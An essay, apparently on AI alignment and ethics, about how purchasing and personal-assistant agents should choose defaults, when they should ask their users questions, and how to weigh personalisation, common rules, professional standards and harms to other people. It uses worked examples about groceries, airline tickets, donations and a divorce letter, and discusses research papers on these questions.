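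The size of the possible loss matters as much as its likelihood. If a wrong guess would waste a $1,140 nonrefundable ticket, a question that costs the user $3 is worthwhile even if only one user in 300 would object to the guess. Asking about food allergies is worthwhile for the same reason, and the agent needs to ask only once. Spread over fifty weekly orders, a $3 question costs the user six cents an order.

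Personalisation can partly replace asking, because an agent that remembers more about its user can interrupt her less. If the traveller has paid for a refundable fare on each of her last eight trips, the chance that she wants something else may be too small to justify asking again.

Questions are less valuable when users can't answer them well. If half the users who need something other than the default wouldn't say so when asked, a question prevents only half the losses, and the agent should ask only when p is above 15%. The shoppers who needed examples before they could choose a sweater's neckline show that this can happen. Each question may also take more attention than the last, and a user who has answered nine may approve the tenth without reading it.

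The calculation includes only the user's money and attention. It leaves out the effects on other people and any value she places on making the choice herself. The second omission matters little when the agent is choosing milk but more with the donation, since part of the point of a gift is that the giver decided where it should go.

### Models that don't notice the question

An agent can weigh whether to ask its user a question only if it notices that the user's instructions leave something open. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested four models for this ability, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models lists of ranked preferences and asked both questions that could be answered from the rankings and questions that couldn't. Accuracy was much lower on the unanswerable questions and fell almost to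 zero in several settings.

The gap was widest when no information appeared to be missing. Suppose a traveller ranks four features of a ticket, from most to least important: nonstop, refundable, a free checked bag, an aisle seat. One ticket is nonstop with an aisle seat, and another is refundable with a free bag. Her ranking doesn't settle which is better, because the first ticket has the features she ranked first and last, the second has the two in between, and she hasn't said how much each one matters.

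On comparisons like this, all four models nearly always chose the set that contained the top-ranked item, even when it was the only item in its set and the alternative contained twenty. In most cases they didn't mention making an assumption. Choosing by the top item is a possible rule, but the traveller never asked for it, and an agent that applies it without saying so has failed to recognise that the traveller's instructions left the choice open.

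Hosseini and colleagues scored an answer as wrong if it stated an assumption and then chose. This is harsh, since stating an assumption is often the best policy for an agent, but the results hardly changed when they rescored those answers as correct.

The obvious remedies had mixed results. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an option helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option when there was enough information. Telling the models not to make assumptions didn't reliably work. Letting them write and run programs removed their errors on very long lists, but they then got every unanswerable set comparison wrong because they wrote the assumption into the program. Newer models may do better, but a developer that tells its agent to ask when unsure still needs to check that the agent recognises when information is missing.

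### What people say they want from AI

One way to approach the moral question is to ask the public. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote, in their own words, for an imagined AI model. Of these participants, 49% asked for truthfulness, and every other value appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers. About 18% opposed AI that tries to influence its users, 12% asked for some kind of customisation, and 1% rejected customisation.

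These figures don't show that more people fear influence than want personalisation. The 18% includes people who complained of left-wing, right-wing or Western bias. The 12% includes people who only wanted different behaviour for different situations, such as work and storytelling, a distinction the question had suggested. The instructions averaged about 40 words, so someone who didn't mention personalisation may still have wanted it. Two people who independently categorised a sample of the answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). The participants were also describing a conversational model rather than an agent that spends their money.

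Many people attached conditions to their wishes, such as "unless explicitly requested by the user", in effect proposing defaults that users could change. They disagreed about what those defaults should be. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of those who mentioned limits on what AI may say or do, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. No single default can satisfy both sides, but a setting that people can find and change might.

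Some of those who opposed influence wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human". Taken literally, this would stop an agent from booking anything, since every choice it makes affects the outcome. More plausibly, people don't want an agent to steer them towards someone else's goals, and want to keep the decisions they care about. On that reading, an agent can choose the eggs but probably shouldn't pick a charity without showing its user the alternatives.

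### An agent fitted to its user

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) compare a shared model to an off-the-shelf suit, which may fit people of average build well, and a personalised model to a made-to-measure one. A personalised model could save users time and give them more control over how it behaves. It could also avoid treating one culture as the norm. When someone asked an earlier OpenAI system what a wedding looks like, it described mainly Western customs.

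Fairness may be the best argument for a tailored default. Suppose a task involves ten defaults, and correcting each one takes $3 worth of attention. A typical user who disagrees with one spends $3, while an unusual user who disagrees with six spends $18, if she notices them all. Kirk and colleagues argue similarly that if personalisation depends on feedback from users, the people whom the defaults serve worst have to do the most unpaid work to improve them. An agent that learned from choices its users make anyway would reduce that burden, but it would have to watch them more closely.

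Personalisation should have limits, and Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control. Laws rule out some things for everyone, companies add their own restrictions, and users decide the rest. For the $200 donation, the law would forbid giving to a terrorist group, the company might exclude unregistered charities, and the agent would choose among the remaining charities according to the user's values.

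A close fit with someone's record isn't always good for her. Kirk and colleagues don't assume that users would, on reflection, endorse what a personalised model gives them. A record of late-night orders may reflect choices a person makes when tired and wishes she didn't. It also shows when she is easiest to sell to, which may be useful to the business behind the agent. The experiments with digital twins found that even a very detailed profile may not predict what a particular person will choose. The case for tailoring is strongest where the agent has seen similar decisions, the user can inspect and correct what it has learned, and nobody else profits from the result.

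### Rules that everyone could accept

Even a perfectly informed agent would have to decide what to act on. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) points out that an AI system might follow a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences (much the same as considered ones), interests or values, and that these can conflict. For example, a woman might tell her agent to order the usual groceries when she intends to feed guests who don't eat meat. Her past orders contain a lot of crisps, her doctor would leave them out, and she believes that factory farming is wrong. The agent would order different groceries depending on which of these it followed.

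Gabriel argues that because people disagree so widely about morality, we should look for fair principles that they can endorse on reflection, rather than the one true set. In the later *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling criticise two popular goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They think that neither gives enough guidance and that both neglect the need to justify what an AI system does to the people it affects. They propose adopting principles produced by a fair process instead. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that such principles could vary to some degree with the activity and local customs.

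Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is one such process. People choose rules without knowing what their own position will be, so they can't favour themselves. Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI* describes five studies, with 2,508 participants, that adapted this thought experiment to rules for AI. If people chose rules for agents this way, they wouldn't know whether their own tastes would be ordinary or very unusual. They would probably accept conventional defaults for cheap and reversible choices, because these save most people time. But they would also want some protection in case their tastes were unusual, such as a rule that the agent must mention any choice that would cost more than $100 to undo.

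Common rules, unlike personalisation, answer the complaint that nobody asked the public how agents should treat them. But adopting a rule doesn't settle how to apply it. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case and cites evidence that raters often face principles that conflict or don't favour either answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters to judges and argues that current methods give them too much discretion with too little scrutiny. If so, raters' own priorities would influence the agent even if the public had written every rule. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, are more pessimistic. They argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions all fail to justify morally controversial outputs,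 because none of them provides enough evidence that the output is right or enough political legitimacy to impose it.

These objections weaken some rules more than others. A rule that agents must "respect family life" would leave almost everything about the divorce letter to interpretation. The $100 rule leaves much less, since a model mainly has to work out what a cancellation would cost. Rules about asking and disclosing are therefore better candidates for common agreement than rules about what to choose, but they leave most choices open. An agent would still need some other basis for choosing between two brands of milk.

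### What a good assistant would do

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences should not be the ultimate target of alignment, because they come from people's values and reasons, change over time, and sometimes don't exist for the choice at hand. They want an AI system to meet the standards that suit its role. For a general-purpose agent, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. She remembers how little she knows about what her employer wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one setting carries over to another. She helps with hard choices without claiming to know the best answer, puts her employer's values ahead of a passing request, and considers other people.

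The divorce letter illustrates the difference. Suppose the woman is furious after a phone call and tells her agent to make the letter as wounding as possible. An agent that matched her current preference would do it well. A good assistant might remind her that she also wants an agreement about the children, and offer to hold the draft until morning.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are less opposed to personalisation than they sound. They think that learning a person's preferences is often adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, because people usually know how to weigh cost against quality, or time against comfort. They mainly object to extending the method to an assistant that helps someone with every part of her life for years.

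They also argue, contrary to the common claim about defaults, that a rater who marks one answer as more helpful is usually judging it by a standard, not reporting which answer she would like for herself. If so, an agent inherits, in part, a pooled opinion about what good help is. The distinction is blurred in practice, since OpenAI told its early raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive. But it still matters to the traveller, who has less reason to complain about an agent that applies a sensible standard of service than about one that applies a stranger's taste in hotels.

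People disagree about roles too, which weakens the role-based view. They might disagree, for example, about whether an assistant should bring up its user's drinking, as a good friend would, or keep quiet about it, as a good butler would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect society to decide collectively what a good assistant is, which brings back the difficulties of agreeing on common rules and applying them. A developer that decided alone could present its own values as professional standards. Even a clear standard may not be specific enough. A good travel agent respects the client's time, but no professional code specifies whether an hour of it is worth $20 or $60.

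### Other people and the user's later self

All these positions limit what a user may have her agent do to others, but they set the limit in different places. The husband who receives the letter isn't the user, so he has no claim to half of its space, but he is entitled to an agent that won't help invent an affair. On Gabriel and Keeling's account, this is because the letter affects him and nobody could justify the lie to him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let the agent refuse to harm someone directly. They add that even if a survey found that most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, the owners of those stories might still deserve a veto.

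Smaller harms are harder to deal with, because a default repeats them. A shopper who orders five pairs of shoes and returns four is a minor nuisance to the shop. If millions of agents did this by default, because it gives each user the best chance of a good fit, everyone would pay for the extra deliveries. Understanding individual users better wouldn't solve the problem, since each user's preference could be reasonable. Someone has to set a limit, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points out that appealing to rules about harm raises the question of who should write them.

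A tailored default can also be unfair to the user later on. After a divorce, an agent that relies on her past orders may keep buying her ex-husband's cereal, which is unpleasant but easy to correct. Suppose, though, that she gave to her church every December for ten years and has since lost her faith. If the agent makes the gift again and she doesn't notice, it will have another year of evidence that she wants to give.

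Dagan and Heller argue that some of contract law's defaults exist to stop today's agreements from restricting people's future selves more than necessary. A developer could do the same for agents by giving old choices less weight, letting users erase them, and having the agent ask again after a move, a divorce or a bereavement. But not every old choice should lose weight. A woman who gambles too much may tell her agent on Monday never to buy her a lottery ticket, whatever she says later, and then tell it on Friday night to buy ten. Both instructions are sincere, and she may know just as much about lotteries on Friday as on Monday. Dagan and Heller's concern for future selves seems to favour Friday's instruction, but respect for her ability to direct her own life may favour Monday's.

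### Disagreements about facts and about values

People who disagree about what agents should do often disagree about both the facts and what matters, so evidence could settle only part of their dispute.

| Dispute | What evidence could settle | What it couldn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored or conventional defaults | How much better tailored defaults predict users' choices, and how much data they need | How much privacy a better fit is worth |
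| Asking or guessing | How often guesses are wrong, and whether users read the questions | Whether choosing for oneself matters when the guess would have been right |
| The user or other people | How much harm a default does to others | How much of the user's convenience should give way |
| The user's earlier or later wishes | Whether she has changed her mind | Which of two sincere wishes should count |

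To separate the two parts, suppose an agent always knew what its user would choose on reflection, and told no one else. Most of the argument between tailored and conventional defaults would disappear, because supporters of conventional defaults mainly want a good guess about someone they don't know. People who favour asking because guesses go wrong would also be satisfied. Those who think a donation should be the giver's own decision would not be, and neither would the husband if his wife, on reflection, wanted a cruel letter.

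The balance between facts and values therefore depends on the task. With groceries, nearly all the disagreement is about facts. A developer can measure how often its users send back the milk and how much a question inconveniences them, and it can use a conventional default until it knows a user better. With the donation, the agent should offer the user a shortlist even if it is fairly sure which charity she will pick, because more accurate guesses would not remove the reason to show her one. With the letter, the agent can offer drafts so that she can choose the tone, but someone has to decide in advance what it will refuse to write about her husband. That decision shouldn't depend on her preferences or the raters' tastes, and the companies that make it now should have to defend it to people in his position as well as to their customers.
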